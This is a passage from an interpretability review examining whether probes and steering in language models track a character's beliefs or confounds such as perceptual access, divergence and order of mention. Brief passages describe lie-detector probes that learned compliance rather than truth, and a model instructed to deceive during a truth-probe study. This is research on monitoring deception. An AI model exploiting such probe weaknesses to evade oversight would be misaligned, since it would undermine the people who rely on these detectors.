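To separate belief from a cue, a researcher can train a probe on stories where the two agree and test it on stories where they disagree. In stories A and B, Sally believes the marble is in the box exactly when she saw it move. In C, E and F, she believes it is in the box exactly when she did *not* see it move. A probe trained on A and B would score 100% on C, E and F if it had learned her belief, and 0% if it had learned whether she saw the marble move.

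A score far below 50% therefore means that the probe has picked up a reliable signal other than belief. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because C, E and F also contain reports, which were absent from the probe's training stories. Adding an irrelevant remark to A and B ("Ben tells Sally that it is raining") would make the training and test stories more alike.

Failing the test would count against the probe but not necessarily against the model. To see why, suppose the model represents both variables perfectly, along two perpendicular directions of length 1, u_b for belief and u_c for access:

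x = m_b·b·u_b + m_c·c·u_c

Here *b* is 1 if Sally believes the marble is in the box and −1 if she believes it is in the basket, *c* is 1 if she saw it move and −1 if she didn't, and m_b and m_c are the strengths of the two representations. In the training stories *b* equals *c*, so all the activations lie on a single line. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights will have its weights along that line too:

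w ∝ m_b·u_b + m_c·u_c

In the test stories *c* equals −*b*, and the probe's score becomes

w·x ∝ (m_b² − m_c²)·b

The probe gets everything right if belief is the stronger of the two and everything wrong if access is stronger. In the second case, the model still represents belief perfectly, and a different probe could read it. The training stories don't favor either one, but training on all six stories would favor belief. If a probe fails on new scenarios after training on A and B but succeeds after training on all six, then the model has a readable belief variable and the standard stories are a poor way to find it.

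No study up to late 2026 appears to have run this test on belief probes, though some come close. Zhu and colleagues found directions on one BigToM task and used them to steer answers on two others, but access predicts belief in the same way in all three. Steele and colleagues found that directions for stated beliefs also control beliefs derived from seeing. The access cue is therefore absent from their training items, but it never conflicts with belief. Sahin and colleagues applied steering directions from stories about beliefs to stories about photographs and to computer code, which tests whether the directions are specific to minds, not whether they track access.

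Research on lie detection shows what the test can reveal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines probes meant to distinguish a model's true statements from its false ones. Most did reasonably well when the model played a character with false views. But true statements usually also comply with the user's request, and nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance when the researchers made truth and compliance conflict. They had apparently learned compliance to a large extent. A new probe, trained to avoid such confounds, did much better on the role-play data, so truth could be read more reliably from the same models. Existing belief probes could likewise have learned confounds that better training could avoid.

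### Patterns in the new stories

A model trained on a more varied data set can still learn patterns specific to that set. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers on three data sets, including ExploreToM. Training on Hi-ToM raised the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 40.6% to 82.9%. But on OpenToM, which was not in the training data, none of the trained models clearly beat the original model's 59.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

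The Hi-ToM result is suspicious because the model, after training on questions up to three levels deep, scored 94.2% on four-level questions, which should be the hardest, but only 73.3% on one-level questions. You's audit suggests this may be because the correct answer to most of the four-level questions is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. Sclar and colleagues had more success with transfer, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ToMi from 68% to 95% by training it on ExploreToM. But ExploreToM includes all three of ToMi's actions, so the two datasets may also share patterns.

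Making the stories sound more natural can reintroduce cues. Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn their bare plots into fuller narratives, and Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose by 12 points, partly because the rewriting sometimes spelled out what characters knew. A human checker agreed with 99% of the answers for the bare plots but only 89% for the fuller stories. Templates avoid this problem, but a probe trained on them may learn the template. A sensible compromise is to train on templates and test on stories that other people wrote, after checking that readers agree on the answers. In story E, for instance, the label is correct only if readers accept that Sally believes Ben.

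Accuracy is also hard to estimate from a small number of scenarios. If each of the six stories had 12 scenarios, an accuracy of 75% on story E would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

The correct answer can also be the wrong label for a probe, because the model may misjudge what Sally believes. If the model predicts that Sally will trust her own eyes over Ben's report, it will answer "box" in story E, and a probe that accurately read the belief the model attributes to her would be marked wrong. Prakash and colleagues avoid this by analysing only items that the model answers correctly. Keeping the errors and scoring them separately would be more informative. A probe that followed the model's mistakes about Sally well before the model was about to name a place would be reading the belief the model attributes to her, even where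 it differs from her actual belief.

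## Photographs and program variables as comparisons

Noor's belief about the milk is false because it is out of date. An old photograph of the pitcher would be out of date in the same way, though a photograph has no mind. A probe that separates false-belief stories from true-belief stories might therefore be detecting divergence, a mismatch between a stored representation and the present state of what it represents. This is another possible explanation of the probe's results besides belief. Better stories about people can't rule it out, because every false belief diverges from the facts. Researchers have to compare beliefs with representations that aren't mental.

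### The false-photograph task

Zaitchik (1990), in *When representations conflict with reality*, gave preschool children a version of the false-belief task that used a camera. In one puppet show, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on a bed and photographs her. Ernie then moves her to the bathtub. The child sees only the back of the photograph and has to say where Rubber Duckie is in the picture. The answer is the bed, just as the answer for Maxi is the blue cupboard, but the child can get it without thinking about anyone's mind.

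Several psychologists at the time thought that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they misunderstand how minds work. If so, they should have done better with photographs. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989), the thesis behind the article, reports that three-year-olds were right about beliefs 54% of the time and about photographs 46%. Four-year-olds scored 89% and 67%. Difficulty keeping track of two objects does not fully explain the errors. When a device dropped one toy down a tube and held another at the top, three-year-olds answered 70% of questions about them correctly in one experiment and 84% in another, where guessing would give 25%. Zaitchik concluded that young children struggle with any representation that conflicts with reality.

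The photograph task became the standard comparison because it closely matches the false-belief task, but some people pass only one of them. Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, found that autistic children passed the photograph task but failed the false-belief task. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, confirmed that the tasks are equally hard on average for three- and four-year-olds, but found no substantial correlation between children's scores on them. In brain imaging, researchers look for areas that are more active during belief stories than during photograph stories. In *Taking common ground into account*, this comparison identified the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, among other areas familiar from theory-of-mind research.

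The match is imperfect, though, because the photograph in this task is not false, as Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015) point out in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*. The photograph correctly shows where something was, whereas a false belief is wrong about where it is now. A misleading sign is a closer match. If an ice cream van has moved to the town hall and its sign still points to the lake, the sign is wrong about where the van is now.

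Arora and colleagues review two imaging studies that used such signs. In a left parietal region, false signs produced as much activity as false beliefs, and more than photographs did. In the corresponding region on the right, false signs produced less activity than false beliefs and about as much as photographs. People's brains therefore seem to respond partly to misrepresentation of any kind and partly to beliefs in particular.

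### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues applied the comparison to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added computer code. In one of their three stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner drives it to Juniper Lane either while she watches or after she has gone. The question is where she would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before or after the move, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The code version has no story at all. Here is a shortened example:

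```
a = ['R', 'G']
b = a.copy()
a[0] = 'S'
```

The model has to say what b[0] is. The answer is 'R', because the second line copied the list before the change. If the second line were `b = a`, both names would refer to the same list, and b[0] would be 'S'. The copy corresponds to a false belief, and the shared list, or alias, corresponds to a true one.

Noor's two stories differ both in whether her belief matches the facts and in the correct answer. Sahin and colleagues separated these differences by building several kinds of prompt pair. The pairs for Alice are as follows, with the correct answer to each prompt in brackets.

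| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Answer the intervention should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| divergence | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
| answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Elm |
| both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

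For each pair, they copied the output of one attention head at the last token of the source prompt into the model's run on the target prompt. They did this for all 1,920 heads, one at a time.

The pairs that differ only in divergence are the most informative. Both prompts have the answer "Elm", so a head that carried only the answer across would change nothing. If the head carries a divergence signal, the model should respond as if Alice had missed the move in the target story. It should then shift towards "Juniper", where the truck started in that story, even though this is the wrong answer to both prompts.

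The causal mediation score measures this shift. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let f(p)[y] be the logit of answer *y* after prompt *p*, let *p* be the target prompt and let *p\** be the same prompt with the copied head output. Then

s = (f(p\*)[y_causal] − f(p\*)[y_target]) − (f(p)[y_causal] − f(p)[y_target])

where y_target is the correct answer to the target prompt and y_causal is the answer in the last column of the table. If "Juniper" is 6 logits behind "Elm" before the intervention and 4 behind after it, the head scores 2.

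The heads that mattered for divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads in the belief task belonged to both groups. When divergence and answer changed together, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores from the two separate changes (a correlation of 0.98 across heads). Gemma-2-27B-it gave a similar result for beliefs. The models therefore seem to solve the task by signalling that the belief is out of date and then retrieving the old or the current location.

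Largely the same heads carried the divergence signal in all three tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, with negative scores set to zero, scores correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The programs involve no perception and contain no phrases such as "unable to see", so neither perceptual access nor words of absence can explain what beliefs and code have in common. A memorised Sally–Anne story cannot explain it either.

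These correlations depend mainly on a few dozen heads, because most heads have little effect on the answer. A correlation of 0.76 leaves more than 40% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some of that will be noise, but some could be specific to beliefs or to photographs.

### Steering beliefs with photographs

The same heads could matter in two tasks but carry different signals in each. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 belief-divergence heads and calculated how each head's average output differed between diverged and non-diverged prompts. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs on new tasks, pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

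On belief prompts, directions from belief prompts shifted the model towards the wrong answer by 20.9 logits, compared with 23.2 for directions from photographs and 15.6 for directions from code. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions.

| Source of the directions | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
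| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The photograph directions did better on beliefs than the belief directions, even though the researchers had estimated the belief directions from the same prompts they tested them on. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads nearly eliminated the effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses part of the same signal for beliefs and photographs. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, so the three tasks don't share everything.

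We can't infer from a shift of 20 logits alone how many answers changed. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues edited the residual stream just before the main retrieval heads with a direction from false-belief and true-belief stories, at four times its normal strength. Adding the direction on true-belief stories reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while control directions left it between 78.2% and 97.8%. Subtracting it on false-belief stories shifted the model by 13.5 logits towards the wrong answer, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%.

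Both edits redirected the retrieval heads' attention, from the old location to the current one or the reverse. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal works like a pointer that directs later heads to the right place in the text. They note that a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias towards one location when there are only two.

### Outdated or mentioned first?

All of these stories mention the outdated location before the current one. A signal for "give the first place mentioned" would therefore match a signal for divergence almost perfectly. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which the photograph stories share. They used code to address it because code can be rearranged more freely.

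The researchers wrote 144 programs that varied which list element the question was about and how much unrelated code came before and after. They measured how much the divergence heads' outputs differed between each pair of programs. If the heads distinguished only copies from aliases, their outputs should be similar for any two copies and different for a copy and an alias. The observed pattern correlated with this prediction at 0.85 for heads chosen on code and 0.78 for heads chosen on belief stories. Correlations with measures of position were 0.30 or lower.

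Copies and aliases also differ in how a programmer writes them, so another experiment put one of each in every program and wrote the copies in three different ways. The divergence heads' outputs still correlated with whether the question was about the copy (0.29 and 0.23), but they correlated more strongly with the position of the queried element (0.41 and 0.50). Sahin and colleagues therefore ran a further test with one-element lists and added comments to put the correct answer at the same position in both programs of a pair. Copying the heads' outputs between these programs shifted the answer about as much as it had without matched positions.

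This rules out absolute position as the explanation, but not order. In a one-element program, the copy's answer is always the value written first and the alias's answer is always the value written last, however many comments surround them. A small change to the program would reverse this:

```
new = 'S'
a = ['R']
b = a.copy()
a[0] = new
```

Now the new value comes first in the text. If the divergence heads still had the same effect, the order of the values could not explain it. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used would allow the same test for beliefs, since half of them name the new place first.

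### What a belief probe could be reading

For some probes, detecting whether a representation diverges from the facts would explain a perfect score. Jamali and colleagues trained theirs to tell false-belief stories from true-belief ones, and in those stories this amounts to detecting divergence. The protagonist label also depends on what is true. Noor's belief diverges exactly when she misses the swap, so the label, which is the XNOR of whether she saw the swap and what is true, is also the XOR of divergence and truth.

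The same rule gives the right label for "true according to the photograph" and "true of the copied list". A probe could therefore score 100% on Noor's beliefs by reading the contents of a stored representation, whether or not it belongs to a person. If the same probe did equally well on photograph stories without being retrained, it would not be specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues ran the corresponding test for steering directions, but nobody seems to have published one for a belief probe.

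The results don't rule out belief-specific processing elsewhere in the model, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. They intervened only at the last token, which comes after the whole story and the question. By then the model may already have computed whether Alice missed the move, and the heads that do this could be specific to people. They also used only three story templates, one code template and two models, and ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. Each story has a single change. They note that they did not test the case in which someone sees an object move and later hears, falsely, that it is back in the old place, as Sally does in story E.

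The opposite strategy is to look for what beliefs have that photographs lack. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied the brain-imaging comparison to 11 language models. They found the units that responded more to ten false-belief stories than to ten false-photograph stories, then switched off the top 1%. Accuracy on three false-belief benchmarks fell no more than when they switched off random units. Switching off units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic lowered accuracy more.

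Sahin and colleagues' findings suggest one reason for this. If a model uses the same divergence signal to answer both kinds of story, subtracting one from the other removes the signal that produces the answers. Ten stories of each kind may also have been too few. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) generated 100 stories per condition and do report causal evidence for units that support theory of mind. However, one of their control conditions only describes people and contains nothing out of date, so a comparison with it could pick out units that track divergence as easily as units that track belief.

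### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

If a painting shows a red cup as blue, a reader has to keep the two colours apart, even though the painting isn't outdated. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the companion to their paper on belief and reality, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether models do this in the same way for every kind of context. Each item gives an object's real colour and a different colour that it has "in the painting", "yesterday", "if things were different" or in Alice's beliefs.

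They trained a small set of directions to switch the model's answer between the two colours in one kind of context, then applied the same directions to the others. They summarised the results as

transfer index = (effect on other contexts − effect of random directions) / (effect on own context − effect of random directions)

An index of 0 means the directions did no better than random ones, and 1 means they worked as well elsewhere as in their own context. The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, and Falcon3's lowest run fell below it, at 0.66. Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical situations than from other contexts. Directions from paintings transferred least well.

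This suggests a rival explanation even broader than divergence, namely a signal that a value belongs to some context other than reality. But the same three models couldn't reliably infer what Carol believed from which painter she had seen. Here the text states what Alice believes, so the result shows how a model selects a stated value, not how it infers a belief.

Each of these items also has only one alternative to reality, so the shared directions might only encode "not the real colour". A better test would use a cup that is blue in reality, green in the painting and red in Alice's opinion. Some evidence suggests that larger models would pass it. In instruction-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, directions for what Alice believes had no effect on answers about what she used to believe, or vice versa.

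### Whether a general mechanism can track beliefs

On one view, a signal that also serves for photographs can still track belief. A shopkeeper who totals a bill with ordinary arithmetic is adding up prices, even though the same arithmetic would work for distances. Likewise, if a signal in the model changes whenever Alice's belief goes out of date, and the model uses it to work out where she will look, then the model is tracking her belief. The signal's use for photographs shows that the model does this with a more general mechanism. We don't require a special-purpose mechanism in people either. Zaitchik argued that children's trouble with false beliefs is part of a wider trouble with representations, which is compatible with saying that older children who pass the task understand belief.

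The other view is that belief involves more than being out of date. Unlike a photograph of the truck, Alice's belief combines with her wish for tacos to send her to Elm Avenue, and she would give it up if someone told her about the move. The copied list only keeps an old value, so it isn't mistaken about the original. The autistic children in Leekam and Perner's study could handle outdated photographs but not false beliefs, so in people, at least, a general ability to handle outdated representations isn't enough for understanding false beliefs. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argue that passing the task takes abilities other than theory of mind, which is another reason not to infer an understanding of belief from whatever mechanism produces a correct answer.

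The first view seems right about what the model does in these stories, and the second seems right that this tells us little about what it would do in others. The difference matters in practice if, for example, a developer wants to use a probe to detect when a user has a false belief. If the conversation includes an old price list that the user knows is out of date, a probe for divergence could report a false belief because of the list, even though the user isn't mistaken about anything.

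## Interventions that test whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a variable that the model never uses. In the earlier example, a model represents a character's belief along one direction, u_b, and the character's perceptual access along a perpendicular direction, u_c. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the activations along u_c. A probe with weights u_b would read the belief perfectly, but changing the activations along u_b would not change the answer.

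A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads, so researchers edit the activations while the model runs and check whether its answer changes. In steering, they add a direction, such as the probe's weights, to the activations. In an interchange intervention, they copy part of the activations from the run on one text into the run on another. They can also remove a direction and see what the model can no longer do.

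Steering along a confounded probe direction carries over the confound. If a probe has learned the direction u_b + u_c, where u_b represents belief and u_c represents perceptual access, steering along it moves the activations along both components. In this example, the access component causes the entire change in the model's output, but the researcher may attribute the change to the belief component.

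### Steering Mistral with belief directions

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B-Instruct through the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes. At every token the model generated, they changed each head's output *a* to

a + α·σ·θ

where θ is the chosen direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. The model answered two-option questions about 100 BigToM stories, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version.

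| Direction of the push | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so general disturbance does not explain the last two results. The failure of the protagonist direction is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger oracle signal overpowered it. But the probe learned this direction from complete statements, and it isn't obvious which of two options "true for Noor" should favour while the model is still choosing.

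The oracle direction comes from a label that does not depend on Noor, yet pushing against it still raised accuracy on false beliefs by 16 points, about half the gain from the joint direction. If the heads carry "did not see" and "not true in the world" separately, the joint direction is the sum of the two, so it may add a push towards "did not see". Both pushes favour the pitcher's original state in every story, which would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. A real false-belief direction would have the same effect by making the model treat every character as mistaken, so the steering results fit either explanation.

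To estimate roughly how much a uniform push could explain, let *m* be the model's preference for the original state over the new one, and suppose steering adds the same amount δ to it in every story. The model is right about a false belief when m + δ is positive and right about a true belief when it is negative. If *m* is normally distributed with the same spread in both versions, a push that lowers accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85% should raise accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to about 57%. Mistral reached 66%, so a uniform push could account for most of the gain. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat reached 74%, against a predicted 58%. However, the share of stories that DeepSeek got right in both versions barely moved, from 37% to 38%.

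Zhu and colleagues' appendix shows that steering corrected 33 of Mistral's false-belief answers, but in 13 of these the unsteered model had already stated the right belief and only given the wrong option letter. For example, it chose the letter for an approaching storm, then wrote that Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing "(but he is wrong)". In such cases, steering may have helped by suppressing the facts, without changing what the model inferred about the character.

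Steering changed ten true-belief answers from right to wrong. In six of them, the model clearly gives the outdated state even though the character saw the change. In one, Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai tree, and the steered model answers that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, adding "(initially)". Three others give the correct letter followed by irrelevant text, so they may reflect a formatting problem.

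The directions also carried over to other material. On ToMi, the joint direction from BigToM raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0% and left general knowledge scores unchanged. On BigToM's task of inferring a belief from an action, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 91% to 73%. A push towards the original state would again have both effects. Stories with three possible places would be more informative, because a push away from the facts favours both wrong places, while a push towards the character's belief should favour only the one the character believes in.

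Bortoletto and colleagues obtained larger gains with a simpler method. For each story, they took the difference between the model's activations for a desired and an undesired completion. They averaged these differences across stories and added the result to the residual stream as the model answered. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true ones. Pushing the model towards "did not see" would not explain why accuracy rose on both.

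The steering vectors might point toward correct answers in general. They also improved every model's results on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Some models may also have tended to choose one option letter before steering. Unsteered Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three BigToM tasks. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this pattern if the correct letter were the same in the true-belief and false-belief versions of each story, as it is in several pairs that Zhu and colleagues print. Breaking that habit would improve accuracy on every kind of question.

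### Tracing how access reaches the answer

An interchange intervention can allow a more specific prediction than "accuracy should rise". Prakash and colleagues used such predictions to trace how the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about their CausalToM stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ran each experiment on 80 pairs of texts for which the model answered the questions correctly.

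Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, whatever their names. The model then finds the answer through what they call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model places one copy of a reference, the address, at an earlier word beside some useful information, the payload, and another copy, the pointer, at a later word. Attention heads at the later word match the pointer to the address and bring the payload forward.

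Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two of these steps. The binding lookback uses the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to find the ordering ID of the drink, which is "second". The answer lookback then uses "second" to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test the answer lookback, the researchers took one text with the answer "coffee" and another with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks. The second text's answer was "tea", the first drink in its story. They copied the activations at the final token of the "tea" text into the run on the "coffee" text, one layer at a time. Beyond layer 56, the model always answered "tea", as it would if the copied activations already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the answer to neither text but is the first drink in the "coffee" story. The copied activations from these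 layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink".

Similar experiments located the earlier steps. Exchanging the activations at the drink words with those from a version of the story told in the opposite order switched the answer to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Exchanging the activations at the characters and containers had the same effect in layers 20 to 34, but only if the activations at the drink words were kept fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together, so they still matched and led to the original answer.

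When a story says whether one character can observe the other, the model uses a third lookback to take this into account. The researchers ran the model on stories in which the character could not observe the other, copied in activations from its runs on versions in which the character could, and checked when the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

| Where they copied activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
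|---|---|
| the sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| the question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| both places together | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two copies worked only when made together. According to Prakash and colleagues, when only one place is edited, the pointer at the question no longer matches the address at the sentence about observing, so the lookback fails. The experiment thus places the model's use of the information about access before layer 34, where the final token begins to hold a pointer to a particular drink.

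On this account, access helps determine what the model retrieves. The visibility lookback may bring forward the observed character's ordering ID. Blocking attention to earlier sentences suggested this, but Prakash and colleagues call it speculation, and stories with two characters can't settle it. When they added a third character, container and drink, none of their three models consistently solved the version with statements about who could observe whom.

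The prompt also includes much of the rule, stating that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. The experiments show how models carry out this rule, but not whether they would apply it without the instruction. A story in which Carla tells Bob what she poured would be a useful extension, though it would need a different prompt. If the same lookback fetched her information after a report as well as after an observation, it would serve a more general purpose than tracking who saw what.

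The layers were similar in BigToM, which includes false beliefs. The final token held a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59. Prakash and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary because they could not repeat all their experiments on BigToM. They also found that the pointer occupied quite different directions in the two data sets, so a probe trained on CausalToM could fail on BigToM even if the model performed the same computation on both.

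The pointer makes it harder to distinguish belief from order of mention. Noor's story mentions oat milk first, so if she misses the swap, the pointer in the middle layers should mean "the first milk". A probe that read this pointer would seem to have learned a surface cue, even though the model uses the same information to give her belief. To tell whether the model selected the first milk because of what Noor saw, researchers have to examine the earlier layers or vary the order in which the story names the milks.

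### One place for the value, another for the choice

A model that answers questions about both Noor and the pitcher must choose which kind of milk to name. Steele and colleagues studied how models make this choice, using texts that state both a belief and the fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They varied the order of the two sentences and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true.

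Their method trains a small set of directions so that copying only this part of the activations has the greatest possible effect on the answer:

x_new = P·x_donor + (I − P)·x_original

Here *P* keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. The researchers trained *P* on some texts and tested it on others, without changing the language model.

At the colour words, they found directions they call a value slot. Copying the part of the activations along these directions from a text with another colour changes the answer to that colour. Such directions control answers about both belief and reality. When the directions were trained on one kind of question, their effect on the other was 95% as large in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, after allowing for the effect of random directions. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 94% when the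 texts were about materials instead of colours. The slot seems to hold "blue" without marking it as Anna's belief.

Yet a linear probe at the same colour words distinguished belief sentences from reality sentences perfectly in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The perfect score in layer 1 suggests that the probe was detecting the words "believes" and "in reality", which come shortly before the colours and would be enough to tell the sentences apart. Taken alone, the probe's result could be mistaken for evidence that the model keeps beliefs and facts apart at the colour words.

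What a probe can decode therefore clearly differs from what the slot carries, but the model may still use the decodable information. Steele and colleagues showed only that the directions controlling the value don't select between belief and reality. To show that the model doesn't use what the probe reads, they would have to remove that information at the colour words and find the answers unchanged.

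The model makes this selection at the end of the question, through directions they call a router. To find these directions, they took the final token of a text about a different object in a third colour, such as a statement that someone believes a box is green. They copied a small part of its activations into an unmarked question about Anna's cup ("The cup is"), which the model normally answers with the real colour, red. The answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be. It would have changed to green if the copied part had carried a colour. The belief router changed the answer this way in 100% of the test items, and a reality router changed the answers to questions about belief to the real colour.

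The two routers are largely separate. Using the belief router to redirect answers towards reality, or the reality router to redirect them towards belief, produced at most 16% of the normal effect in the three main models. In additional tests on Qwen models, the figure reached 28%, just under the 30% limit the researchers had set before running Mistral and OLMo.

They then removed each router from an ordinary run, without copying anything from another text.

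| Model | Question about | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 77% | 2% |

Removing the router for belief moved the answer towards the real colour, and removing the router for reality moved it towards the colour Anna believed. Removing random directions, or the router from the wrong position, had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a steering gain because it shows that the model depends on these directions when it answers normally.

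A router might detect only the word "believes". To check, Steele and colleagues trained a router on texts with "believes" and applied it to texts with "reckons" and "is convinced". It still selected the attributed colour, and the donor text's colour replaced it in at most 1.4% of cases. The router therefore probably doesn't detect just that one verb. But they tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all three expressions attribute a belief explicitly.

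Perceptual access can't explain the router results because the texts state the belief, but a router may work differently when the model has to infer the belief. The router may also handle something more general than belief, since the same researchers found much the same directions at work for paintings, hypothetical situations and yesterday. Sahin and colleagues' divergence signal, which seems to direct later heads to an old or a current location, also suggests that models choose between stored values by some kind of pointing. Nobody has yet shown that the router is the same as that signal or the pointers in Prakash's lookbacks.

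One of the checks on the router also failed. Copying a belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. The check was uninformative on Mistral, because the router scored 66.7% and random directions scored 63.3%. Only three of five runs on Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different random seed, met the stricter standard that includes this check. The routers separated more consistently, but the method probably disturbs the model in ways Steele and colleagues don't fully understand.

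### Parts of a probe direction that do little

Even when a probe's direction as a whole affects a model's answers, much of what the probe gives weight to may not affect them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to deceive while judging factual statements true or false. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, and removing its direction from layer 20 changed 18% of the model's answers.

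The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

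Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. So an edit that changes a probe's output may have little effect on the model's answers.

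The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The effect also depended on how they selected the features. Sixteen features chosen for both their activity and their alignment with the probe changed 17.6% of answers. The study therefore shows that a large weight in the probe is a poor guide to a feature's effect on the answer, at least for this probe, model and layer. It doesn't show that probes miss what models use.

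Nobody seems to have done the same for a belief probe. If one could split Zhu's joint direction into parts for what Noor saw, what is in the pitcher and what she believes, steering with each part alone would show which produced the gain.

### Whether a fitted subspace is the model's own

Steele's method searches for directions that change the answer in the desired way, so it can be expected to find some. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raised this difficulty. As Steele and colleagues put it, a subspace that passes an interchange test may be a product of the flexible search rather than part of the model's own mechanism.

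They reply that they allowed only linear subspaces and subtracted the effect of random ones. They also point to results that the search didn't aim for. Directions trained on belief questions worked on reality questions, directions trained on stated beliefs worked on beliefs derived from seeing, and the two routers could not replace each other. Removing a router also disrupted the model's ordinary answers, which would not happen if its directions mattered only during copying.

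The last two points matter most. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because a few directions chosen at random from thousands will rarely include one relevant to the answer. The removal results are harder to dismiss, but they cover only two models, and one of them, Qwen, answered the belief question correctly only 60% of the time.

The objection applies less to Prakash's experiments, because many of them copied the whole activation vector at a token and so did not involve a search for directions. Prakash also predicted that the intervention would make the model answer "beer", an answer it gave for neither text when it ran normally. Another account of the computation could still lead to the same predictions, but it would have to explain why the model gave that answer only when the intervention was made at certain layers.

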